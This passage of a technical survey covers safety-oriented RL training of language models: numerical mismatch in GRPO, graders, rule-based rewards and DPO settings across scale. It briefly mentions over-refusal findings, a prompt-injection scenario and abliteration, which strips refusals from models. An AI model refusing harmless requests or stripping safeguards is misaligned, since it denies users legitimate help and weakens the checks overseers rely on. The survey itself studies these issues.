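Olmo 3's system keeps generating answers until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed scores. In the example above, that would take about 830 prompts instead of 64. Ai2 found that this made training much more stable, because the effective batch no longer shrank as the model improved. An outsider using plain GRPO would apply the same published formula with far fewer mixed-score prompts in each batch.

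A filter that works for math may not suit safety. Microsoft typically generates 16 answers to a problem, continues to 128 if the success rate is in an acceptable range, and trains on the problem only if between 10 and 80 percent of the answers succeed. This filter would exclude a harmful request that the model handles safely nine times out of ten, even though a 10 percent failure rate is serious in a public chatbot.

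### When two copies of the model disagree

Although the generator and the trainer load the same weights, they usually give a token slightly different probabilities, a difference called the training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap for a token $y_t$ as

$$\delta_t=\log \pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t)$$

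where each probability also depends on the prompt and the text so far.

Much of the gap comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format. Adding 0.5 to 0.5 and then adding 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2, because the format can't store 2.5, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. Real training uses more precise formats, but it also does far more additions, and the two programs do them in different orders. Even one program may change the order when it handles a different number of prompts at once. Bugs in either program can add to the gap.

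The mismatch tends to be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and activate only a few for each token. A tiny difference in the scores that select the experts can make the two programs activate different ones, and their results then diverge much further.

The gap is small on average but can be large for individual tokens. In one test on a math problem, the generator continued the words "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by a line break. In a longer run, the largest gaps approached 1.0, which means one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

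Small gaps can also add up over a long answer. If the trainer always gives each token a log-probability 0.001 higher than the generator does, the ratio for each token is about 1.001, well within the 0.8 to 1.2 range that GRPO's clipping allows when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. But over 8,000 tokens the gaps add up to 8, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. If the gaps were just as likely to be negative as positive, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical difference would be only about 9 percent.

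### Why the errors build up

SFT can use text from a completely different model without becoming unstable, as STAR-1 did with answers from DeepSeek-R1. It may seem strange that RL can collapse because of rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin explain this by splitting the average update at each point in an answer into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{gen}}[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{gen}}[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{gen}}(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

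Here $R$ is the reward, $s$ is the change in the weights that would make the chosen token more likely, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s$ over the tokens the generator might choose. The signal depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. The drift pulls the trainer toward the generator's probabilities regardless of which tokens those are, and it is zero if the two programs assign the same probabilities.

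For example, suppose the model can begin an answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives "Sorry" a probability of 70 percent. The update raises the model's score for "Sorry" by 0.30 units each time the generator picks "Sorry" and lowers it by 0.70 each time the generator picks "Sure". If the generator also picks "Sorry" 70 percent of the time, these changes cancel out on average. If it picks "Sorry" 71 percent of the time, the score rises by an average of 0.71 × 0.30 − 0.29 × 0.70 = 0.01 units per answer.

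One such push does little harm. But the system then copies the trainer's new weights to the generator, which may again give "Sorry" a slightly higher probability than the trainer does, so the next update pushes in the same direction. The error can keep growing in RL because the generator changes along with the trainer, whereas in SFT the text comes from a fixed source and the model can settle once it matches that source.

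GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. The expected advantage is still positive after an opening that usually leads to a good answer, so the trainer moves toward the generator there.

### Testing the mismatch on its own

A run can also collapse because the learning rate is too high or the model has learned to exploit the grader. To separate the mismatch from these causes, the zero-mismatch study uses VeXact, a purpose-built generating engine that runs the same model code as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order, so its probabilities match the trainer's exactly.

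They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on math problems. The two runs differed only in whether vLLM or VeXact generated the answers. They used REINFORCE, a simple RL method without clipping, because clipping could hide the effect.

The vLLM run improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems kept for testing, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the test problems. Since only the generating engine differed, this is strong evidence that a mismatch can ruin a run that would otherwise succeed.

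The same pattern appeared with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell to about 0.40 under both usual ways of setting up the calculation, and under one of them it later collapsed to almost zero. VeXact also did better in repeat runs with other random seeds and on a small Llama model.

### Why the usual warning sign can fail

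Computing the ratio in GRPO requires each token's old probability. A system can either use the value the generator recorded (bypass mode) or have the trainer recalculate it from the saved weights (recomputation mode).

Engineers often check whether training is becoming unstable by watching an estimate of the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In recomputation mode, the trainer computes both sets, so the estimate contains no information about the generator.

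Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer recomputes it as 0.55, and an update raises it to 0.56. The ratio of the updated probability to the recomputed one is 0.56 / 0.55, or about 1.02, which looks like a normal small step. The ratio to the generator's probability is 0.56 / 0.50, or 1.12. One common KL estimate, $(r-1)-\log r$, is about 40 times as large for the second ratio as for the first.

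In the GRPO experiment, the KL readings in recomputation mode stayed close to those of the healthy VeXact run for the first 700 steps, although the reward had already begun to fall. Meanwhile, the mismatch was distorting the updates in different ways for good and bad answers. Another common KL estimate made the problem even harder to detect because its value for each token can be positive or negative, so errors on different tokens can cancel out.

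Bypass mode made the mismatch visible in the KL readings but didn't fix it. The trainer still uses its own probabilities to calculate each weight update, which may not have the intended effect in the generator. In a small test on grade-school math, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

An outsider can easily check for this by saving the generator's log-probabilities and comparing them with the trainer's. Readers can't tell which mode the software was in just from knowing that a paper used GRPO.

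### Ways to reduce the damage

Making the trainer and generator compute identical probabilities removes the mismatch, but it requires slower calculations and a lot of engineering. Most systems correct for the mismatch instead. The standard method, importance sampling, multiplies each token's update by a ratio $k$, the trainer's probability for that token divided by the generator's. A few tokens have very large ratios, which make the updates erratic, so truncated importance sampling caps $k$ at a fixed value such as 2. Masking methods ignore tokens or whole answers with extreme ratios.

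*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight known remedies for the mismatch and one new one on three mixture-of-experts models. The researchers trained each model on grade-school math problems and tested it on five math benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over three runs.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
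|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| RL without correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated ratio | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop: ignore tokens outside a fixed range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop: ignore tokens whose probabilities diverge too far | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| Truncated ratio for whole answers | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Ignore whole answers with extreme ratios | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
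| GSPO: optimize whole answers instead of tokens | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16, a more precise number format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated importance sampling, the new method | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new method had the highest average on every model. It caps the ratio at $1+2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token. The cap is 1.23 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 3.07 for one with a probability of 0.1. It is higher for unlikely tokens because the same numerical disturbance changes their ratio much more than it does for likely ones.

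The margins are often small, though, and even the uncorrected runs beat the original models. GSPO did worst on Qwen1.5-MoE but was the best of the older methods on Qwen3-30B, so a group can't assume a remedy that worked for one model will work for another.

Details mattered more than the choice of method. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on Qwen1.5-MoE, average accuracy fell from 31.4 to 8.9 percent. Their own method normally stops the cap from getting too tight on tokens with probabilities very close to 1. Without that safeguard, its accuracy fell from 34.8 to 29.0 percent, below that of RL with no correction. A paper that reports that its system "used importance sampling" without giving the settings omits details that can greatly affect accuracy.

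The zero-mismatch study was more favorable to existing methods, finding that capping token ratios and also rejecting whole answers with too much mismatch came close to matching VeXact. But the researchers could judge these corrections against VeXact. They point out that without such a reference, people mostly set the thresholds by trial and error.

Marek and Ryabinin use another method, score centering, which subtracts the drift from each update directly. It did best when the generator used very low-precision numbers. When the generator's weights were up to 64 steps old, it worked better combined with importance sampling. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) later found that the method can get worse as the generator falls further behind. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as partly a problem of how training progresses, and lowers the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer,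 which it identifies as an early sign of instability.

### How serious is the problem?

Researchers disagree about how often the mismatch causes a collapse. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated answers with 8-bit numbers for speed but trained with 16-bit ones, which increased the mismatch. With truncated importance sampling, the 8-bit runs learned about as well as the 16-bit ones on both an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Without the correction, the smaller model lost accuracy. In the larger model, the mismatch grew during training even with 16-bit numbers.

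Marek and Ryabinin also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an 8-bit generator, and training stayed stable for 800 steps without correction. When they stored some of the generator's intermediate results in 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps. They suggest that a mild mismatch does the same damage as a severe one but takes longer.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the vLLM run in the VeXact experiment broke down after 280 steps even though nobody had deliberately degraded the generator. One possible reason is that the run allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short ones. The two experiments also used different software and training data, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

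All of these stability experiments used math or number puzzles. Safety training could be less vulnerable, because a refusal may be only a few dozen tokens long and a small safety run may end before the errors build up. The first reason doesn't apply to reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they refuse.

Microsoft's report comes closest to showing the problem in safety training. The company trained separate versions of its model for science and math, for programming and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, all with the same basic RL recipe. Early in the project, small numerical differences between generation and training sometimes accumulated until a run diverged. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps before the collapse. Microsoft instead collected successful answers from the failed run, used them to fine-tune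 a model that had not been through RL, and restarted RL from that model. It later changed its infrastructure to remove the numerical mismatch.

But the collapses that Microsoft AI shows are from the science and math run. Microsoft AI reports using the same recipe for the safety run, but does not report a collapse there.

Some of Microsoft's fixes also changed the reward. As answers got longer, the model began mixing foreign words into its English reasoning, and these passages coincided with jumps in the mismatch, so Microsoft added a reward for staying in English. A group that copied this reward without knowing its purpose might think it was only about style.

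A published safety experiment used settings very similar to those of a math run that failed. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) used GRPO with batches of 64 prompts, mini-batches of 16, eight answers per prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The small GRPO experiment with VeXact used the same four numbers. The safety paper lists no correction for mismatch among its RL settings. This doesn't show that the safety run had a problem, but researchers should measure the mismatch instead of assuming that it only matters in math.

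### What the open frameworks supply

Outsiders can start from RL frameworks that several organizations publish. These frameworks connect a generating engine to a training engine and handle the queues, weight transfers and standard algorithms.

| Framework | Main developer | Training / generating software | Large documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's trainers / vLLM | Setup guide for a model with 72 billion parameters |
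| OpenRLHF | Open-source community | DeepSpeed / vLLM | Support for models with 70 billion parameters |
| verl | ByteDance, with outside contributors | FSDP or Megatron / vLLM or SGLang | Setup guide for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion |
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA | Megatron / vLLM | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion |
| slime | Z.ai and Tsinghua University | Megatron / SGLang | GLM-5, 744 billion |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | FSDP / vLLM | INTELLECT-3, 106 billion |
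| Open Instruct | Ai2 | DeepSpeed / vLLM | Tülu 3, 405 billion |

DeepSpeed, FSDP and Megatron are software for spreading training over many chips, and SGLang is an alternative to vLLM. A setup guide is weaker evidence than a finished model because it shows that the developers have planned for a model of that size, not that anyone has trained one. Most of the finished models in the table also come from the organization that built the framework, which had its own engineers and hardware.

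Still, the frameworks cover much of what a small group needs. Yu and colleagues, who work at two American universities, ran RL on a 30-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues used verl to train a model of the same size on 16 H100 chips. Users can turn on their 8-bit generation with one line in a settings file, though the team strongly recommends turning on importance sampling with it.

NVIDIA's system shows how much a framework can coordinate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NeMo RL controls the training loop while a companion package, NeMo Gym, connects it to the tasks and graders. The training software, generators, tasks and judge models all share one cluster of machines. Every RL stage runs asynchronously, and the generators receive new weights without waiting to finish their current answers.

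Open frameworks also let outsiders find faults. Because verl's code was public, the VeXact researchers could replace its generating engine and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Outsiders can't run that kind of test on a developer's private system.

### Renting the system instead

A group can also pay a company to run the training system, for example through Tinker, a service Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. Customers write the training loop on their own computers and choose the data and the rewards, while the company generates the text and computes the updates on its chips. Tinker uses LoRA instead of training all the model's weights.

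This removes most of the engineering, including weight transfer and recovery from hardware failures. But it also prevents customers from replacing the generating engine or inspecting its calculations, so they depend on the company to keep the mismatch small. They can still compare the log-probabilities from generation and training if the service provides both. Thinking Machines Lab has worked on this problem. It published a method for making a model's calculations independent of the number of prompts it handles at once, and VeXact builds on that method.

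### What a safety team still has to bring

The frameworks and the hosted services run a training loop with whatever prompts, grader and settings the user provides. Neither comes with a complete, tested safety recipe.

Ai2's Olmo 3 release is unusually complete, but its RL dataset has no dedicated set of harmful requests. Its prompts, about 100,000 in all, cover math, coding, instruction following and general chat. The 32-billion-parameter model's safety score still rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when Ai2 extended the RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps. Safety can evidently improve as a side effect of other training, but a group that wants a model to follow a particular policy needs prompts that test that policy.

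Microsoft collected harmful prompts from outside vendors, its own staff and automated attacks, and added borderline requests that the model should answer. For tasks with several steps, a team also needs an environment, a simulated setting where the model can use tools without causing real damage. Existing environments for programming tasks don't automatically test whether an agent will, for instance, leak a customer's private data when a malicious web page contains instructions to do so.

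Users also have to choose the settings. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding*, verl ran the training, but the researchers had to choose the learning rate, the clipping limits, the penalty for overlong answers and whether to use a KL penalty, which they turned off. They also had to choose a grader, and used Qwen3Guard, an open model that labels answers as safe or unsafe and detects refusals.

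## Can outsiders replace the developer's labelers and graders?

An RL run needs a score for every answer, and developers first based those scores on the judgments of paid workers. A group without such a workforce can base them on a public dataset, a written set of rules, a downloaded safety classifier or a commercial model.

### What labeler tooling does

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Anthropic used before constitutional AI. A worker wrote a message in a chat window, the software showed two answers, usually from a 52-billion-parameter model, and the worker picked one to continue the conversation. Workers picked the more helpful and honest answer when collecting helpfulness data, but when collecting harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful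 answer. They also marked how strong each preference was, and Anthropic left out the weakest ones.

Near the end of the project, Anthropic retrained the reward model and the assistant about once a week and put the new assistant into the chat window. Workers then compared answers from the current model, including any new mistakes. A reward model becomes less reliable as answers improve beyond the ones it learned from, and fresh comparisons help it keep up. Crowdworkers preferred the models Anthropic trained this way, but the fresh comparisons covered only helpfulness:

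| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers, as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Almost all the harmlessness comparisons came from the first assistant, so Anthropic's own safety labels in this project were nearly as static as a downloaded dataset.

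At one stage, about 20 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, and let them decide for themselves what counted as harmful. Its researchers later agreed with the workers' choices only about 63 percent of the time.

OpenAI screened its workers more closely. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by browsing the web, reports 56 contractors, a paid trial period, and 74 percent agreement between researchers and labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports about 40 contractors who agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Even a developer's labels contain many errors. If two labelers choose independently and are equally likely to pick the better answer,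 73 percent agreement means that each is right about 84 percent of the time, and 63 percent agreement means about 75 percent.

Written guidelines can improve agreement, but a gap in them can ruin a training run. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which experienced annotators rated four varied answers to each prompt. The instructions didn't specify how many of the harmless prompts should include a refusal as an example of a bad answer, and only a third did. The resulting model refused every harmless prompt in the test set, even though safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data. The researchers had to add refusals by hand and retrain the model. The paper describes weekly checks of a sample of labels as a normal part of finding such gaps.

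Labeling also gets harder as the model improves. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023), and the share of pairs that annotators found almost equally good rose sharply over time.

Outsiders can build the labeling software. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a web app through which more than 13,000 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, including writing, labeling and ranking messages. Outsiders would find the weekly cycle harder to copy, because they would have to keep training and serving new models while keeping the same trained people available to judge them.

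### What people label now

Those figures come from older work, and in more recent work people often check what a model has written instead of labeling answers in bulk. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 built general preference pairs both by assuming that a stronger model's answer was better than a weaker model's and by using a GPT model as the judge. Combining the two methods worked best. The first method resembles the automatic labels that made models less safe in *More is Less*, so a safety team should test it before relying on it.

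In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three people with experience in AI safety reviewed model-written prompts and scoring guides, and labeled answers. All three gave the same label 97.88 percent of the time before discussing disagreements. That is far above the older figures, but these experts applied a detailed specification to one answer at a time, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two answers by intuition.

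People still catch errors that models miss. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of RL for safer agents, uses 200 training examples to compare scoring guides written by three models with a version that people had revised. The scores were broadly similar, but the human-revised guides were generally stricter. This evidence suggests that a small group can get useful human oversight from a few trained people, though it doesn't establish how many labelers the largest companies employ today.

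### Public preference data

The simplest substitute for labelers is a dataset of their past decisions. Anthropic has published its labelers' comparisons as HH-RLHF. Two other widely used datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, combine human preferences with labels for specific kinds of harm.

These datasets also preserve the faults of the instructions given to the original labelers. In the constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues say that their earlier harmlessness data probably favored evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Anthropic later told the workers evaluating its models to prefer answers that explained the objection, but the old comparisons still reflect the old instructions. A group that trains a reward model on them may unintentionally get an evasive assistant.

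Public data can still make a model much harder to jailbreak. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already resisted 84.3 percent of jailbreak attempts. DPO on the dataset's preference pairs raised this to 98.2 percent, but the model's score on a test of general chat quality fell from 50.0 to 31.7. SFT on the dataset's safe answers reached only 88.3 percent and lowered chat quality even more.

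### Written rules instead of labelers

A group that wants its own policy can write down the rules and have a model apply them. Constitutional AI does this with broad principles. Bai and colleagues found that using the model's probabilities as training targets worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, and that drawing on 16 principles gave a more reliable reward model than using one. An outsider can copy both methods with an open-weight model, which always gives access to its probabilities.

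Mu and colleagues argue that broad principles leave the model too much discretion. Their rule-based rewards divide a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". A grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer, and the system adds a weighted sum to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

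$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R_{\mathrm{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a bomb recipe at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. If the statement "contains disallowed content" has a weight of −3 and the grader gives it a probability of 0.95 for the recipe, the recipe's total falls to −0.85. If the grader gives it a probability of 0.01 for the refusal, the refusal's total falls only to 0.47. The software searches for weights that rank example answers in the right order with a margin of at least 1. There are so few weights that a laptop can do this in a couple of minutes.

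The rule-based method needs little human labeling. OpenAI's researchers labeled 518 answers to test and improve the grader's instructions, and models generated the rest of the safety data. In the researchers' blind comparison of the final models, the one trained on human safety labels produced no disallowed content but complied with only 84.7 percent of harmless requests. The rule-based model avoided disallowed content 97.3 percent of the time and complied with 97.0 percent of harmless requests. A model trained only to be helpful scored 93.6 percent on avoiding disallowed content and 98.1 percent on compliance, so both methods started from a fairly safe baseline.

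OpenAI published the code, the grader instructions and some example data. An outsider still has to supply a helpfulness reward model and a grader. OpenAI used a large model without safety training as its grader because that model identified disallowed content more precisely.

### Does the grader have to be large?

The original experiments suggest that it does. Harm identification improved with model size in the constitutional AI paper, and letting larger models reason before answering improved it further. Mu and colleagues measured the effect directly by testing graders of four sizes on their labeled answers:

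| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Average accuracy on yes-or-no statements |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large, about the size of GPT-4 | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance. But when the researchers trained the same medium-sized model with graders of different sizes, its safety score stayed about the same, while weaker graders made it refuse more harmless requests. A group that tested only for harmful answers would not notice that its grader was too weak.

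In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested the critique step of constitutional AI on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The original recipe starts from a model with no safety training, which outsiders usually can't download. The researchers approximated one through abliteration, which suppresses refusals by removing one direction from a model's internal activations. They gave each model 90 harmful requests, 15 in each of six categories, and had it answer, criticize its answer and rewrite it. They did not train the models further.

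The two Llama-based models improved most. One of them, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful rewrites in several categories. The other, an ordinary Llama model, often identified the harm but only added a warning and left the dangerous content in place. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify their answers as harmful, and some of their critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer.

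These results compare model families rather than sizes, and abliteration may explain much of the difference. Abliteration barely changed the Llama models' benchmark scores, but it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgments from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, close to chance. Afterward, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, but it still scored between 74 and 84 percent in most categories of a multiple-choice safety test. So a small model that writes poor critiques might still be able to choose the safer of two answers, which is the task constitutional AI gives its feedback model.

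Newer small models are also better graders than one would expect from the old size comparisons. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the judgments of many models with the labels in public safety datasets. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of answers correctly labeled safe or unsafe. The last column gives the percentage for which the model also identified the right category of harm, averaged over four datasets.

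| Grader | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (commercial) | 89.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (commercial) | 85.1 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose open model | 89.6 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, an open safety classifier | 88.2 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, an open safety classifier | 84.5 | 81.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier | 80.6 | 69.6 | 1.8 |
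| GSPR, trained from Qwen3 8B | 91.5 | 82.7 | 77.9 |

An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 at classifying examples as safe or unsafe. GSPR did better, but it had trained on other examples from the same datasets. The results for assigning categories matter to a group with its own policy. Llama Guard scored almost zero on that task because it kept using its built-in output format and did not apply the categories in its instructions. It can still serve as a grader for a group that accepts its standards.

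RL magnifies some of the errors made by a grader that is 85 percent accurate. Suppose a model writes eight safe answers to a prompt, and the grader independently mislabels each one 15 percent of the time. The chance that it labels all eight correctly is only 27 percent. In the other 73 percent of cases, GRPO treats the mislabeled answers as worse and adjusts the model, even though all eight answers are safe. Random errors tend to cancel out over many prompts, but if the grader consistently mislabels any answer that mentions drugs, for example, the model learns to avoid the subject.

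### Moving the dependence to a commercial service

Many academic groups avoid weak graders by paying for strong ones. STAR-1 used GPT-4o to select its training examples. *RUBAS* got its scoring guides from GPT-5.1. *Rubricon* (2026), which covers health questions rather than safety, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to score rollouts during RL. Even GSPR, which produces an open grader, began with 1,383 examples of reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

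*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an RL reward that adds together four scores from a single language model: whether the trained model's reasoning assesses the risk, whether its reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. The grader follows guidelines that a different model wrote for each prompt. With 64 prompts and eight answers to each, a grader that assigned the four scores separately would make 2,048 judgments for a single update.

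The method section describes this grader only as "a powerful LLM", which is not enough information for an outsider to reproduce the rewards. Naming a commercial model would help, but the company that runs it could still change or withdraw it. An open-weight grader can stay the same for as long as someone keeps a copy.

Strong language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of comparisons of general preferences, and agreement between people and models was close to that or higher. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) measures agreement about harm on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between a model and human annotators was 0.786, compared with 0.807 between people.

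That model ranked answers in nearly the same order as people did, but it tended to rate them as less harmful. This may not matter in GRPO, because an error that is the same for every answer cancels out. But if the developer turns the score into a pass or a fail, a lenient grader would pass some answers that people would reject, and training would make those answers more likely.

### Training without labels or a grader

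Shen and colleagues tried to remove the external judge altogether. Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), rewards a model for being confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model strongly favors one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. The reward for an answer of $T$ tokens is the negative of its average entropy:

$$r=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,\qquad H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

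SIRL needs no labels because it trains a model on the model's own confidence. It generates four answers to each prompt, using prompts the researchers took from PKU-SafeRLHF, and uses GRPO to make the more confident answers likelier. It measures confidence by entropy, which is lower when the model is more certain of the next token. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 97 and 3 percent, the entropy is about 0.13. If it gives each 50 percent, the entropy is 0.69. Models that have been through safety training tend to be more confident when they refuse. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, entropy averaged 0.48 for safe responses to jailbreaks and 1.16 for harmful ones.

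The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that each model resisted, averaged over 20 types of attack.

| Model | Before | RLHF with an existing safety reward model | DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3 | 87.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 99.9 |

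SIRL did slightly better than DPO, and scores in mathematics and programming mostly held steady or rose. The gain came from the confidence signal. The larger Llama model resisted 85.2 percent of attacks with random rewards and only 72.1 percent with the reward reversed.

But the reward doesn't measure whether an answer is safe, so confident instructions for making a weapon would score higher than a hesitant refusal. Safe and harmful answers also overlap considerably in entropy. If entropy follows a bell curve for each, the reported gaps imply that a randomly chosen safe answer has lower entropy than a harmful one about 76 percent of the time for the larger Llama model and 66 percent for the smaller one.

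The reward also cannot distinguish a necessary refusal from a needless one. Shen and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps because further training increased the risk of refusing harmless questions. SIRL's sample responses are mostly one-line refusals, and the paper did not include a benchmark for over-refusal, so the near-perfect results may partly reflect models that refuse too readily.

SIRL also depends on earlier safety training. Meta or Alibaba had already taught all four models when to refuse, and SIRL reinforced that behavior. It can't teach a rule that the original developer left out, or correct one that a new user disagrees with. If a hospital wanted a model to discuss dangerous drug doses with its nurses, but the model already refused confidently, SIRL would make it refuse more often.

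## Do methods and settings chosen at one scale work at another?

Outsiders usually test safety training on small models. Most of the studies described so far used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion. A group that can afford only one full run on a large model would like to choose its methods and settings on a small one first.

People who warn that small experiments don't carry over to large models may mean that the best settings, such as the learning rate, change as models grow. They may instead mean that the best method changes, so developers who compare methods on small models choose the wrong one. Or they may mean that nobody can predict large-scale results from small runs at all.

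If only the best settings change with scale, an outsider can still follow a published recipe and search for new values. If the best method changes too, small studies can't show which recipe to follow at a larger scale. If results at one scale don't predict results at another, a group without a developer's budget can learn little about how a developer's model will turn out. Most of the evidence comes from chat and mathematics, so its relevance to safety has to be checked separately.

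### How the best DPO settings change with size

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports DPO runs on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After the same SFT, each model trained on about 259,000 preference pairs that Ai2 had released with Olmo 3. The researchers tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and DPO's β on every model, and up to nine more on some.

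They scored the results on four chat benchmarks, where a language model judges the answers, and on seven fixed tests of abilities such as math and common sense. One of the chat benchmarks gives each model an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess. If two models' ratings differ by $d$ points, the higher-rated one should win this share of comparisons:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best version would beat the worst about 84.5 percent of the time. DPO improved the model by 176 points, enough to win 73.3 percent of comparisons with the SFT-only version. Choosing the two settings well therefore made a bigger difference than using DPO at all.

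The worst settings left the model below its starting point, the SFT version. If the 176-point gain is for the best settings, the worst ones left it about 119 points below the SFT version, and it would win only about a third of comparisons between the two. These settings weren't extreme, since the learning rate and β each varied only by a factor of eight.

The best learning rate rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell as the models got larger. To see whether settings transfer, the researchers ranked the nine shared combinations of settings by chat quality at each model size and calculated the correlations between the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The rankings for the two smallest models agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, and those for the three largest had correlations between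 0.48 and 0.82. But every correlation between one of the two smallest models and one of the three largest was negative.

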